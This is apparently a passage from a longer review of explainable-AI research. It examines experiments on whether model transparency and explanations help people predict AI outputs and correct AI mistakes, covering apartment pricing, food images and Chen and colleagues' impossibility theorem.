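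Apartment 11 did have an actual price, but its results are harder to interpret. The four groups did not differ significantly in deviation (F(3, 994) = 1.03, p = 0.379), yet people with transparent models had clearly larger prediction errors (F(1, 994) = 31.98, p < 0.001). For any estimate between the actual price and the model's price, deviation and prediction error add up to the gap between the two prices, so a larger prediction error would mean a smaller deviation. Both results can hold only if a fair number of people answered outside that range. Some may have guessed even higher than the model, which increases both measures. Prediction error is the better guide here, and it agrees with the result for apartment 12.

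The group without a model estimated the actual price of apartment 11 more accurately than the groups with a model (t(1245) = −7.99, p < 0.001). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the model's price acted as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates toward it even when people know they should adjust.

### Were New York prices to blame?

Apartments on the Upper West Side are so expensive that participants from elsewhere may not have trusted their own judgement. The second experiment therefore divided prices and maintenance fees by ten, to match typical US homes, and repeated the procedure with 750 new people. The results were much the same:

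- The transparent two-feature model was again the easiest to predict (t(594) = −10.41, p < 0.001).
- People again followed it no more closely than the opaque eight-feature model (t(594) = 0.49, p = 0.626).
- People with transparent models again corrected the price of apartment 12 less (t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001). This time, the effect was about a third of a standard deviation.

In the first experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the transparent two-feature model than in the opaque eight-feature one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The difference was not significant in the second experiment (p = 0.303). *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites the apartment study as evidence that greater interpretability can increase overconfidence. That is a loose reading, because the repeated finding concerns how people responded to a wrong price, not how confident they said they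 were.

### Measuring how far people move

Deviation has the same weakness as counting matching answers, because it is also small for people who agreed with the model all along. For the third experiment, the researchers used weight of advice, which needs an estimate from before the person sees the model's price (u₁) and one from after (u₂):

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|.

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a model price of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000 has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. It is 1 for someone who adopts the model's price and 0 for someone who doesn't move. The weight is undefined if the first estimate equals the model's price. Because the formula uses absolute values, someone who moved away from the model's price, from $800,000 to $600,000, would also score 0.5.

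It was difficult to get a first estimate that the model had not influenced. In a pilot, participants estimated an apartment's price, saw the model's price, and revised their estimate before going on to the next apartment. Those with the transparent two-feature model gave first estimates closer to the model's price, which they had not yet seen (t(239) = −3.42, p < 0.001). They had probably learned how the model priced bathrooms and floor space and begun to price apartments the same way, so their first estimates were no longer independent of its output. In the main experiment, 1,000 new participants therefore estimated all twelve prices before they heard anything about a model.

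Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the transparent two-feature and opaque eight-feature models (t(819) = 1.27, p = 0.205), so the earlier result did not depend on the choice of measure. But this comparison again varies both transparency and the number of features. The analysis that separated them found a clear effect of transparency (F = 10.47, p = 0.001). The signs of the published statistics imply that people gave more weight to the transparent models and slightly less to those with two features, so the two effects partly cancelled out. On ordinary apartments, then, people followed transparent models more closely in this experiment but slightly less closely in the first. The safest conclusion is that transparency has no consistent effect on reliance in ordinary cases.

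A fifth group saw the opaque eight-feature model's prices under the label "Human Expert". They gave the advice about as much weight as people who knew it came from a model (p = 0.704).

The harm from transparency disappeared in this experiment. People with transparent models corrected the prices of apartments 11 and 12 about as much as people with opaque ones (p = 0.337 and p = 0.847).

### Pointing out what is odd

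Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons why the effect disappeared in the third experiment. The first is information overload. In the first two experiments, the weights on the screen may have distracted people from the apartment's features, but in the third, people had already looked at every apartment before the weights appeared. The second is anchoring. In the first two experiments, participants gave their own estimate while looking at their guess of the model's price, so those who could predict the model well had a high number in front of them whenever the model's price was too high. In the third, they saw their own first estimate instead.

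The fourth experiment tested this account on 800 new people. It used only the two-feature model and removed the anchor by not asking participants to guess the model's price. It included two unusual apartments, both invented. One was apartment 12 from before, and the other had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet, for which the model's formula gives $1.14 million. On these two apartments, half of the participants saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was odd and were asked to take this into consideration. The table shows the average estimates.

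| Model and message | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Opaque, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Transparent, warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Opaque, warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

This time the researchers used the signed difference u_a − m, so that an estimate above the model's price would not count as a correction. Without the warning, people with the transparent model stayed closer to its inflated prices (t(393) = −3.65 and t(395) = −3.51, both p < 0.001). The harm can therefore occur even when people don't guess the model's price first, although guessing may increase it.

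With the warning, the gap of about $110,000 disappeared for the larger apartment (t(401) = −0.004, p = 0.996). For the smaller one, it shrank to about $50,000, and this remaining gap was not statistically significant (t(394) = −1.64, p = 0.101). A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the reduction was statistically reliable only for the larger apartment.

This fits the idea that people with transparent models overlook odd features, but it isn't direct proof. The warning drew attention to the layout but also asked people to take it into account, which anyone could take as a hint to give a lower price. It lowered the estimates of people with the opaque model too. The researchers did not record what participants looked at or ask them to think aloud, so nobody knows how many had noticed the third bathroom without help.

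### How far the results apply

The participants were lay people with a few minutes' practice, and someone who builds or audits models might use the same weights very differently. The researchers themselves saw from the weights that the model would overprice extra bathrooms, and they designed the unusual apartments around that error. Transparency helped them predict the error because they had time to look for errors and knew how to read a linear model.

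The evidence on correcting mistakes comes from three apartments across the four experiments, and only one of them was real. In all three, the error comes from how the model prices a bathroom, and a person can spot it from the features. One of the ordinary test apartments, with three bedrooms and two bathrooms, sold for $2.53 million, $560,000 more than the two-feature model's price. This error is larger in dollars than the one on apartment 11, but nothing about the layout suggested it. The experiments therefore show how well people notice strange inputs, which is only one part of predicting a model's errors.

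The unusual apartments always came last in the first three experiments, because the researchers wanted to avoid a known effect in which people trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake. By then, participants in the first two experiments had seen twenty ordinary apartments and may have stopped looking closely at the features. Every group saw the same order, so order alone can't explain the difference between transparent and opaque models. The difference might still be smaller among people who expect unusual cases.

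Asking people to predict the model's output and then the true price of the same apartment may also affect the second answer. Someone who has just worked out that the model will predict $1.5 million may find it harder to estimate the price independently. In the first two experiments, every group with a model guessed its output first, but the guesses differed between groups, so this step may have affected the groups differently. A study could avoid the problem by using separate items for the two tests, or by varying the order and checking whether it matters.

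These are differences between groups, so they don't show that the individuals who predicted the model best corrected it least. There is some evidence against such a simple trade-off. The group with the transparent eight-feature model was the worst at predicting the model, but the harm from transparency on apartment 12 did not differ significantly between two and eight features (p = 0.069 in the first experiment and p = 0.129 in the second). If predicting the model well caused the harm, the harm should have been confined to the two-feature version. The project's public repository contains the data and code, so researchers could examine this person by person.

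### Other experiments on understanding and decisions

No other team seems to have repeated the apartment experiments. Related studies have mostly found that explanations don't help people catch errors, but haven't found that they do harm. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) found that people made more accurate decisions with an AI's predictions than without them, but found no conclusive evidence that explanations improved accuracy further. Participants could tell to some extent when the AI was right or wrong, and explanations did not significantly change this. The best predictor of their accuracy was the AI's accuracy, as one would expect if they mostly followed it.

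Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, measured how well people understood a model and how the same people used its advice. In one experiment, 782 participants predicted whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. In another, 561 predicted whether an area of forest was mainly spruce or fir. In a pilot, 83% of people had said they knew more about reoffending than about forests. For each of 32 cases, participants gave an answer alone, saw the model's prediction and then gave a final answer. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw one of four kinds of explanation: the overall importance of each feature, each feature's contribution to the particular prediction, similar past cases, or a change that would have led to a different prediction (a counterfactual).

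Participants answered questions testing their understanding of the model only after they had finished all 32 cases, so the questions could not influence their decisions. The apartment experiments used the reverse order. People who paid close attention to the model in order to decide well would also have learned more about it, so making the decisions could still have affected their answers.

Wang and Yin tested whether explanations helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it only when it was right. On the forest task, many of the explanations did none of these things. On the reoffending task, feature contributions met more of the three goals, but counterfactuals did not seem to help people trust the model at the right times. Perhaps people can use an explanation only if they know enough about the subject to judge whether the model's reasons make sense.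 But predicting crime and identifying trees differ in many other ways, and the experiments did not vary people's knowledge of the subject separately from the task.

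## Food images: the same AI tested with both tasks

In the apartment experiments, the same people predicted the model's price and then estimated the true one. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, gave the two tasks to separate samples, using the same pictures of food and nearly the same explanations. People predicted the AI's output equally well with either of two kinds of explanation. People estimating the true outcome corrected many more of the AI's mistakes with one kind, but most of them preferred the other.

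### Twenty-four plates of food

For each plate, the question was whether fat made up at least a given percentage of its nutrients. Buçinca and colleagues simulated the AI, so they could decide when it made mistakes. It answered correctly for 18 of the 24 plates (75%). Its six mistakes came at the same points in the series for every participant, three in each half, but the plates it got wrong varied from person to person.

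Participants saw one kind of explanation for the first 12 plates and the other kind for the rest, in either order:

- **Examples:** four pictures of other plates that the AI considered similar. The researchers call this kind inductive, because people have to work out from particular cases what matters.
- **Ingredients:** a list of the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. The researchers call this kind deductive, because people go from general facts, such as that bacon is fatty, to a conclusion about the plate.

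Either kind of explanation could expose a mistake. For a plate of apples and beets, the AI listed avocados and bacon. In another case it mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and people could see the error by comparing the plate with the example pictures.

In the simulation test, participants saw the plate, its true fat content and the explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. The researchers recruited 200 people through Mechanical Turk and analysed responses from 183, after excluding those who failed simple questions such as what colour the sky is.

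On the outcome test, participants answered the question about the plate themselves, without seeing the true fat content. Of the 102 people in this analysis, 65 saw the AI's answer with explanations, 19 saw its answer alone, and 18 worked without the AI.

### Equal scores and opposite preferences

The table compares the two tests. The figures marked "calculated" are not in the paper but follow from its percentages, assuming that the AI's answer was wrong whenever its explanation was wrong.

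| | Simulation test: examples | Simulation test: ingredients | Outcome test: examples | Outcome test: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all plates | 64% | 64% | 74% (calculated) | 73% (calculated) |
| Correct where the AI was right | 72% (calculated) | 72% (calculated) | 78% | 81% |
| Correct where the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
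| Share who trusted this AI more | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| Share who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |

The simulation scores did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, either overall or on the AI's mistakes. On the outcome test, overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but the 15-point gap on the AI's mistakes was significant (F(1, 64) = 7.02, p = 0.01).

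The two groups trusted and preferred different versions of the AI. People who predicted the AI's output trusted it more with examples (p = 0.02) and preferred that version (p = 0.001). People who made their own decisions trusted it more with ingredients (p = 0.01) and preferred that version (p = 0.05), and 68% of them found it more helpful.

People without the AI answered 46% of the questions correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Those who saw the AI's answer alone got 68% right, and those who also saw explanations got 74% (p = 0.02 for the difference). Someone who copied the AI every time would have got 75%.

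### What the averages hide

Participants scored 64% on the simulation task, where guessing would be expected to score 50%. They knew each plate's true fat content, so they also knew the correct answer to the AI's question. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, they would have scored 75% if they had ignored the explanations and always predicted that it would answer correctly.

This calculation, which is not in the paper, can be extended by separating the AI's mistakes from its correct answers. Always predicting the true answer would have matched none of the mistakes and all of the correct answers. Compared with that strategy, participants matched about 40% of the mistakes, which added 10 points to their overall score, but only 72% of the correct answers, which subtracted 21. They had some idea of where the AI would go wrong, because they predicted a mistake in 40% of the cases where it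 made one and in 28% of the cases where it didn't, but this difference was too small to make up for the false alarms.

The overall scores on the outcome test are also misleading. Weighting the two success rates by the AI's accuracy gives

- examples: 0.75 × 0.78 + 0.25 × 0.63 = 0.743;
- ingredients: 0.75 × 0.81 + 0.25 × 0.48 = 0.728.

This calculation is not in the paper either. The totals differ by only 1.5 points, although people corrected the AI's mistakes far more often with examples than with ingredients. Mistakes made up only a quarter of the test, and people did slightly worse with examples when the AI was right, which offset part of the gain. If the success rates stayed the same, the two kinds of explanation would tie for an AI that was right 83% of the time, and ingredients would be about a point ahead at 90%.

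The group without the AI scored 46%. Because the AI's mistakes fell on different plates for different people, this is a fair estimate of how well people would have done alone on the plates the AI got wrong, though it is imprecise because the group had only 18 people. People who saw ingredients got 48% of those plates right, so the wrong advice doesn't seem to have made them worse. People who saw examples got 63% right, so the pictures probably helped them judge the plate or notice that the AI had misread it.

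### Paying attention because the test requires it

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the difference between the tests to attention. Thinking takes effort, and people avoid it when they can. To predict an AI's answer, they have to study its explanation. When they make their own decision, they want to get it right, and they can accept the AI's answer without reading the explanation.

On this account, people preferred examples on the simulation test because examples were less work. Participants on that test rated ingredients as slightly more demanding than examples (2.94 against 2.79 on a five-point scale), and 61% said that ingredients required more thinking. The researchers suspect that people on the outcome test accepted the AI's answer to avoid the effort of checking the ingredients, which would explain why they corrected fewer of its mistakes. People may also have thought that an AI whose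 explanations were harder to follow must be more competent.

The account is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly. The outcome test included no question about mental effort and no measure of how closely people read the explanations. Participants in the simulation test also did not have to study the explanations, because they would have scored better by repeating the true answer.

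The results also fit a nearly opposite interpretation, in which people missed the AI's mistakes because they paid attention to its explanations rather than because they skipped them. On the simulation test, the fat content was already on the screen, so people didn't need a list of ingredients to learn about the plate itself. On the outcome test, they had to judge the fat content, and a list containing nuts and cream cheese directly helps with that. People who read such a list carefully and believed it would find it helpful, but they would be misled when it was wrong.

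### Eleven people thinking aloud

To learn how people reasoned, Buçinca and colleagues had 11 other people, mostly graduate students, think aloud while taking the outcome test in person. Eight preferred examples, nine said they trusted examples more, and ten found them easier to understand. Their preferences resembled those of people who took the simulation test, even though this group took the outcome test.

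The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made people pay more attention to them. If so, thinking aloud, a standard method for studying how people use a system, changes the behaviour it is meant to reveal. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If only 37% of such people preferred examples, as in the online outcome test, eight or more out of 11 would do so in about one in 50 such studies. But the 11 also differed from the online workers in age and education, and a researcher was in the room with them. A better test would randomly assign people to talk or stay silent.

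Their behaviour also differed from the online results on mistakes. Many said mistakes were easier to spot with examples, yet they agreed with the AI's wrong answers more often when it showed examples.

Their comments suggest how the two kinds of explanation might affect decisions. When shown examples, people often judged the plate first and then used the pictures to confirm their judgement. When shown ingredients, they tended to assess the AI's list and its answer before deciding. This fits the idea that a wrong list misled people who had read it, but comments from 11 people talking as they worked are weak evidence of what silent users do.

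### How strongly the results count against simulation tests

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that results from simulation tests may not predict how people perform in real decisions. The overall scores are poor evidence for this, because the two kinds of explanation did about equally well on each test. A researcher who ran only the simulation test would have been right about overall accuracy but would have missed the difference between the explanations when the AI was wrong.

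The 15-point gap is based on three mistakes per person for each kind of explanation, or 195 answers from the 65 participants. Its 95% interval, calculated from the published F statistic, is roughly 4 to 26 points. The paper does not directly test whether this gap is larger than the one-point gap on the simulation test. A rough calculation suggests that it is larger, by about 3 to 29 points.

The reversal in preferences is clearer. The share of people who preferred examples was 25 points higher on the simulation test, with a margin of about 14 points. This shows that a task can change which explanations people prefer, but it doesn't show that predicting the AI is a bad measure of understanding, because preferences are not simulation scores. The simulation participants preferred examples, the kind of explanation with which people caught more of the AI's mistakes when making their own decisions.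 The strongest finding is that the people making those decisions preferred and trusted the other kind, even though they caught fewer mistakes with it on the same task.

Several other differences between the experiments could have contributed to the reversal:

- The simulation test showed the true fat content, and the outcome test did not.
- The explanations on the outcome test also stated the AI's answer, which the simulation test had to hide.
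- The simulation participants had to imagine which AI they would prefer for judging fat content, a task they had not done.
- The pay was $2 for about seven minutes on one test and $5 for about ten on the other.

The simulation test also had no group without explanations, so the study can't show whether either kind of explanation helped people predict the AI. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and report that the main results were significant again, though they give no figures for the repeat. The repeat makes it less likely that the results were due to chance, but it doesn't remove the differences between the tasks.

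### Later experiments with examples

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) is the closest parallel. It tested a system that advised on insulin doses for people with type 1 diabetes, and compared two ways of explaining the advice. One gave rules, such as the temperature above which the system would have advised a different dose, and the other gave examples of similar past situations. After 18 practice cases, 45 people without diabetes predicted the system's advice for 30 new cases. Another 45 chose doses with the help of a system that was right two thirds of the time.

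Neither test found a significant difference in accuracy between rules, examples and no explanation, but with only 15 people per group, both could easily have missed real differences. Rules did make people better at naming the factor that had decided the system's advice, and both rules and examples led people to follow that advice more often than they did without an explanation.

In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) gave both tests to the same 274 people. Participants first identified birds in 12 photographs, answering once alone and again after seeing the AI's answer, which was right for seven of the photographs. They then predicted the AI's answers for four new photographs. The table shows how the explanations affected participants' reliance on the AI in the first task.

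| Shown with the AI's answer | Switched from a wrong answer to correct advice | Kept a correct answer against wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Highlighted features | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Two similar photographs | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Similar photographs with highlights | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

Explanations with similar photographs appeared to make the AI easier to predict, yet people who saw them accepted more of its wrong advice. This supports the general warning that a better simulation score need not mean better decisions, but it contradicts what the food study reported about which explanations help people resist mistakes. The two percentages for similar photographs add up to 128, almost the same as the 130 for no explanation, so the photographs mainly made people follow the AI more often, without making them better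 at judging when to follow it. The analysis was exploratory, and the simulation test used only four photographs.

Two larger experiments are also evidence against a general advantage for examples. In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users’ Decisions* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023), 659 people classified handwritten digits and 665 judged whether reviews were positive or negative. Inductive explanations were the most persuasive in both experiments, even when the AI was wrong.

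Other results are closer to those of the food study. In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (2024), 501 people used an AI's help to decide which mushrooms were safe to pick, and similar examples improved their decisions more than heat maps or descriptions of visual concepts did. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud while they guessed people's incomes or professions. With examples, participants got about 71% right on both tasks, better than the AI's 62.5%. With highlighted features, they got 61% and 64%. When the AI was wrong, highlighted features made participants less accurate than they had been alone, but examples did not.

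The researchers acknowledge that thinking aloud may have helped those 26 people. Their examples also contained more information than Casolin and colleagues' photographs. Each example showed the AI's prediction for a similar case and the correct answer, so participants could see when the AI had been wrong about both similar cases, and many treated this as a warning. The bird photographs had no labels. In the food study, people could see without labels that churros are not fries. Examples may help people catch mistakes only when something in them makes the mistake visible, which would explain much of the disagreement between these studies.

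### Prediction as a minimum requirement

Baer and colleagues accept that scores on simulation tests don't forecast how well people will decide with an AI's help, but they defend the test as a minimum requirement. They argue that explanations that can't help people predict an AI in a controlled setting, where prior knowledge is of no use, are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. On this view, a good score only means that an explanation is worth testing with real decisions, while a bad score is a reason to drop it.

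This is a sensible way to save money, since experiments with realistic decisions are expensive, as Buçinca and colleagues also point out. But it would not have helped with the food images, because both kinds of explanation had the same simulation score. A researcher would have kept both or dropped both, and dropping both would have lost the one that helped people correct the AI's mistakes.

The requirement also doesn't hold in every case, because an explanation can improve decisions without making the AI more predictable, as the random highlights did in the hotel review experiment that Guo and colleagues re-analysed. A picture of a similar meal may help someone estimate the fat on a plate even if they learn nothing about how the AI works. A poor simulation score is therefore a good reason to doubt that an explanation improves decisions by helping people understand the model, but it doesn't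 rule out that the explanation helps them with the task directly.

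## Why an explanation can raise one score and not the other

In the apartment experiments, people who saw the weights of a simple model predicted its prices better but were no better, and sometimes worse, at correcting its mistakes. Chen and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect such results in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. They prove that an explanation computed only from the model can help a user predict the model's output, but adds no information about the true outcome beyond what the output provides, unless the user knows something about the subject. The proof needs assumptions that don't always hold, and the exceptions help show when explanations improve decisions.

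### What the user knows and what is on the screen

The theory starts from the true outcome f, the model output g, the model error z and the user's beliefs about each. Chen and colleagues then add task intuitions, which are the user's existing beliefs about the subject, such as that people with large debts default more often. Task intuitions may be false, and they don't include general abilities such as telling the colours of a chart apart.

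They also add the explanation, which they assume comes from the model alone. That assumption holds for most of the methods in earlier sections, such as LIME, which never uses the true outcome.

What a user can still learn from an explanation depends on whether they already know the true outcome and whether they can see the model's output. In an emulation task, such as naming the object in a photograph, the model is meant to reproduce human judgement, so people's own answers serve as the ground truth. In a discovery task, such as predicting who will default or spotting fake hotel reviews, people don't reliably know the answer. Many tasks fall between these two types.

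| | Output hidden | Output shown |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation task | The user knows the truth and has to predict the output | The user knows the truth, the output and whether the model is wrong |
| Discovery task | The user has to work out all three | The user knows the output and has to judge the truth and whether the model is wrong |

A simulation test must hide the model's output from the user. In an emulation task, the user already knows the correct answer and can assume the model will give it, as in the experiments with ImageNet photographs. Buçinca and colleagues in effect turned a discovery task into an emulation task for half of their study, because the people predicting the AI's answers could see the true fat content of each plate.

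Most outcome tests belong in the bottom right cell, where researchers can't tell from the results how users reached their answers. A loan officer who answers "will default" may have first noticed that the model was wrong, or may have first decided that the borrower would default and then concluded that the model was wrong. Researchers often attribute better decisions to users knowing better when to trust the model. Chen and colleagues point out that people may instead have learned something about the task directly from the output, and that researchers can't distinguish the two accounts from accuracy alone.

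### Two theorems and an alien

Chen and colleagues prove that when the model's output is hidden from the user, an explanation computed from the model can bring the user's predictions closer to that output. The output and the explanation both depend on g, so the user can learn something about g from the explanation and use it to predict the output. This holds for both emulation and discovery tasks. The theorem establishes only that improvement is possible, so it is consistent with the many experiments in which explanations made no measurable difference.

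Their impossibility theorem covers outputs that the user can see. Without task intuitions, an explanation computed only from the model can't improve the user's knowledge of the true outcome, or of whether the model is wrong, beyond what the output provides. For an emulation task this is trivial, because the user already knows everything about that input. For a discovery task, the argument goes as follows:

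1. The application and the model completely determine the explanation. It would be the same whether the borrower later repaid or defaulted, so any information it contains about the borrower must come from the application or the model.
2. A user without task intuitions can't interpret the application, so only information from the model can help.
3. Chen and colleagues assume that the output is the best answer the model can give for that input. Any useful information in the model has therefore already gone into the output.
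4. The user's best policy is to accept the output, with or without an explanation.

Such a user therefore can't outperform the model, and the formula for aided scores gives the same result. Someone who can't tell right outputs from wrong ones accepts both at the same rate, A. On a task with two answers, they score a·A + (1 − a)(1 − A), which never exceeds the model's accuracy a if the model is right more than half the time.

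Chen and colleagues illustrate both theorems with an alien who knows no human language and works with a model that sorts texts by topic. An explanation highlights "basketball" as an important word. The alien can learn that the model labels texts containing this string of bits as "sports", and will then predict the model's output better. If the model gave that label to an article about a politician who once played basketball, a human reader would see the mistake immediately, but the alien would have no reason to suspect one because it doesn't know what sports are.

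### How task intuitions help

Human readers can use the same highlight because they can compare it with what they know. Chen and colleagues describe two ways to do this. People can judge relevance, meaning whether the model used the right information, so they may distrust a prediction of reoffending that relies on race. They can also judge mechanism, meaning whether that information moves the prediction in the right direction. If a model treats more education as a sign that someone will reoffend, its prediction is suspect.

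These judgements improve decisions only if the intuitions about where the model fails are correct. In one well-known dataset of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" is a useful clue to whether a review is fake, even though it looks irrelevant. Paid writers had invented reviews of Chicago hotels, and people who make up a stay tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood. Rejecting every output that relied on "Chicago" would throw away good advice. A reader who worked out why the word matters would learn something about fake reviews that they could use later without the model. Chen and colleagues call this expanding human intuitions.

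The theorem shows that task intuitions are necessary, but having them is not enough. Participants in the apartment experiments presumably knew that three bathrooms are odd in a one-bedroom apartment, but they seemed to use that knowledge better after a warning.

### An experiment with scripted explanations

To test how intuitions affect people's use of explanations, Chen and colleagues asked 242 US adults whether various people earned more or less than $50,000 a year. Each profile described either someone in their mid-twenties with a master's degree or someone in their late forties with a middle-school education, so age and education suggested opposite answers. Participants saw eight profiles, each with a model output and an explanation, both scripted by the researchers. The explanation named either age or education as the more important feature.

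Of the participants, 136 saw the features' real names. The other 106 saw only "feature A" and "feature B" with numerical values, so they had little intuition to apply. This second group agreed with 70.6% of the outputs, compared with 54.3% in the group with named features (t = 7.29, p < 0.001).

The researchers then looked at 70 people in the named group who had said beforehand that education matters more than age and that income rises with both.

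| Output | Explanation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the intuitions | Names education | 90.7% |
| Fits the intuitions | Names age | 83.6% |
| Contradicts the intuitions | Names education | 22.1% |
| Contradicts the intuitions | Names age | 25.0% |

The top two rows are the best test of the explanations because both have the same outputs. A high income for a 24-year-old with a master's degree makes sense if education is the reason, but not if age is. The difference was small, 127 agreements out of 140 against 117, but statistically significant (p = 0.017). The much larger drop to the bottom rows is weak evidence about explanations because, as Chen and colleagues note, people who ignored the explanations would also have disagreed with those outputs.

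The finding that people follow a model more when they lack intuitions depends on which outputs they were shown. Half the outputs contradicted common sense, so anyone who answered from intuition would have agreed with the model about half the time. On the outputs that fitted their intuitions, the 70 people who saw named features agreed with the model 87% of the time on average, more than the overall rate for people who saw anonymous features. If a model usually gives sensible-looking answers, people with intuitions might well follow it more. The people who saw named features had also just answered questions about what determines income, which may have encouraged them to rely on their own views.

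Chen and colleagues say that the experiment doesn't directly validate the theorems. The profiles were invented, and the researchers measured only agreement with the model, not whether participants learned more about the true outcome or the model's errors. The experiment also had no simulation test and no group without explanations. It does support the idea that people judge an explanation by what they already believe, which is how explanations affect decisions in the theory. It also shows that real people differ from the user in the proof, who would accept every output if they had no intuitions, whereas the anonymous group rejected 29% of them.

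### Where the assumptions fail

The impossibility theorem limits only the best score a user could achieve, so an explanation can still raise the score of someone who falls below that limit. For example, someone who knows nothing about borrowers might reject some of a good model's outputs at random. An explanation that merely persuaded them to accept every output would raise their score. This may have happened with the random highlights on the hotel reviews.

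The ideal decision-maker in Guo and colleagues' *Explanations are a Means to an End* also gains nothing from explanations, but that is because they know too much about the task, whereas the alien knows too little. Real users fall between the two. Guo and colleagues describe a "misinformed" user, who gets only a blurred version of the information in the input, and a "misoptimizing" user, who has the right beliefs but sometimes chooses the wrong action. An explanation can help a misinformed user if it is easier to learn from than the raw input.

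The theorem also covers one input at a time and treats the user's beliefs as fixed, but users can learn from feedback over many inputs. The workers in Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game had no useful intuitions about defects, but they learned which objects the AI got wrong because the game revealed the right answers, which were information from outside the model. In an appendix on repeated use, Chen and colleagues argue that seeing more outputs doesn't remove the limit if users have no intuitions to combine with them.

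The most questionable assumption is that the output already uses everything in the model that could help a user predict the true outcome. Suppose the bank's model predicts "will repay" for 100 applicants, giving 50 of them a 90% chance of repaying and the other 50 a 60% chance. If these figures are accurate, 5 people in the safer half and 20 in the riskier half will default. The output alone doesn't distinguish the two halves, but a user who also sees the percentages and knows they are reliable can tell that most of the errors are in the riskier half, even without knowing anything about borrowers.

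This user would still answer "will repay" every time and be right 75 times out of 100, so the percentages wouldn't improve their outcome score. But they could use the percentages to pass the doubtful half to a more experienced colleague. Chen and colleagues' own survey lists confidence scores among the explanations that researchers have tested. For such scores, the theorem holds only if users must answer yes or no to whether the model is wrong and can't say how likely an error is.

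Designers can also deliberately include information about the truth in an explanation, in which case the theorem no longer applies. For example, Chen and colleagues suggest telling users that the model is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" is an important word.

### Explanations that let the user check the answer

Some explanations let users confirm an answer they could not easily have found themselves. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that explanations help with decisions only to the extent that they let users verify the AI's answer this way. In their main example, an AI answers whether there is a way through a maze and highlights a path. Users can check the path by tracing it, which can be much faster than finding one.

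A user who can always recognise a correct answer accepts all of the AI's correct outputs and attempts the remaining problems alone. If the AI's accuracy is a and the user's own accuracy on the problems the AI gets wrong is h₀, the score is a + (1 − a)·h₀. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that is right only 10% of the time and a person who is right 80% of the time. Together they score 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, so even a poor AI raises the score a little if its answers are easy to check.

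This is the reverse of the alien's situation. The highlighted path improves the user's answers but doesn't show how the AI searches mazes or when it will fail, so it won't necessarily improve a simulation score. Fok and Weld therefore consider that, for a single decision, verifiability matters more than faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A justification invented after the fact is good enough if the user can check it. The weights of a large linear model may be perfectly faithful, but they don't help the user check whether its answer is true.

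Verifiable explanations are consistent with the impossibility theorem because they still depend on task intuitions. The maze user needs to know what counts as a valid path, and without that knowledge the highlighting would be no help. Checking an explanation can also confirm the model's answer without being able to refute it. If the highlighted path runs through a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the maze may still have another way out.

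Highlighting the text behind an answer can help users check some answers but not others. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the user can confirm it by reading one sentence. If an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, the user may be reassured, even though the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. Fok and Weld call such an explanation plausible but wrong. If a correct output comes with a bad reason, the user may reject the output or have to solve the problem from scratch.

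Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanations allowed verification. In the five where they did, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The other 24 included the apartment experiments, the food study and both of Wang and Yin's tasks. In 21 of these, people with the AI did not outperform both. In the remaining three they did, but they did as well when shown only the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, and the experiments' results were already public. The tasks also differed, and puzzles and factual questions may suit people working with an AI regardless of the explanation.

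Guo and colleagues reject verifiability as a general requirement because information can improve decisions without confirming any particular answer. For example, a note that the model is unreliable for self-employed applicants doesn't confirm whether any of them will repay, but it could lead a loan officer to rely more on their own knowledge in those cases. This objection seems right, and it matters most for predictions about the future. An explanation given today cannot confirm that a borrower will still be paying in eighteen months. Fok and Weld make a related point with an example of two identical applications, where one borrower repays and the other defaults.

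Error prediction is the natural test of verifiability, because users judge whether the displayed answer is right. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, gave 19 undergraduates a language model's answers to competition mathematics problems. The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the model's worked solution. The gap is about four judgements out of 152, so the solutions probably had little effect.

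The solutions did help three language models that had to judge the same answers without intermediate reasoning, raising their average accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. These models could follow a solution but had no opportunity to work one out. The students could already solve many of the problems, so they had less to gain from the solutions.

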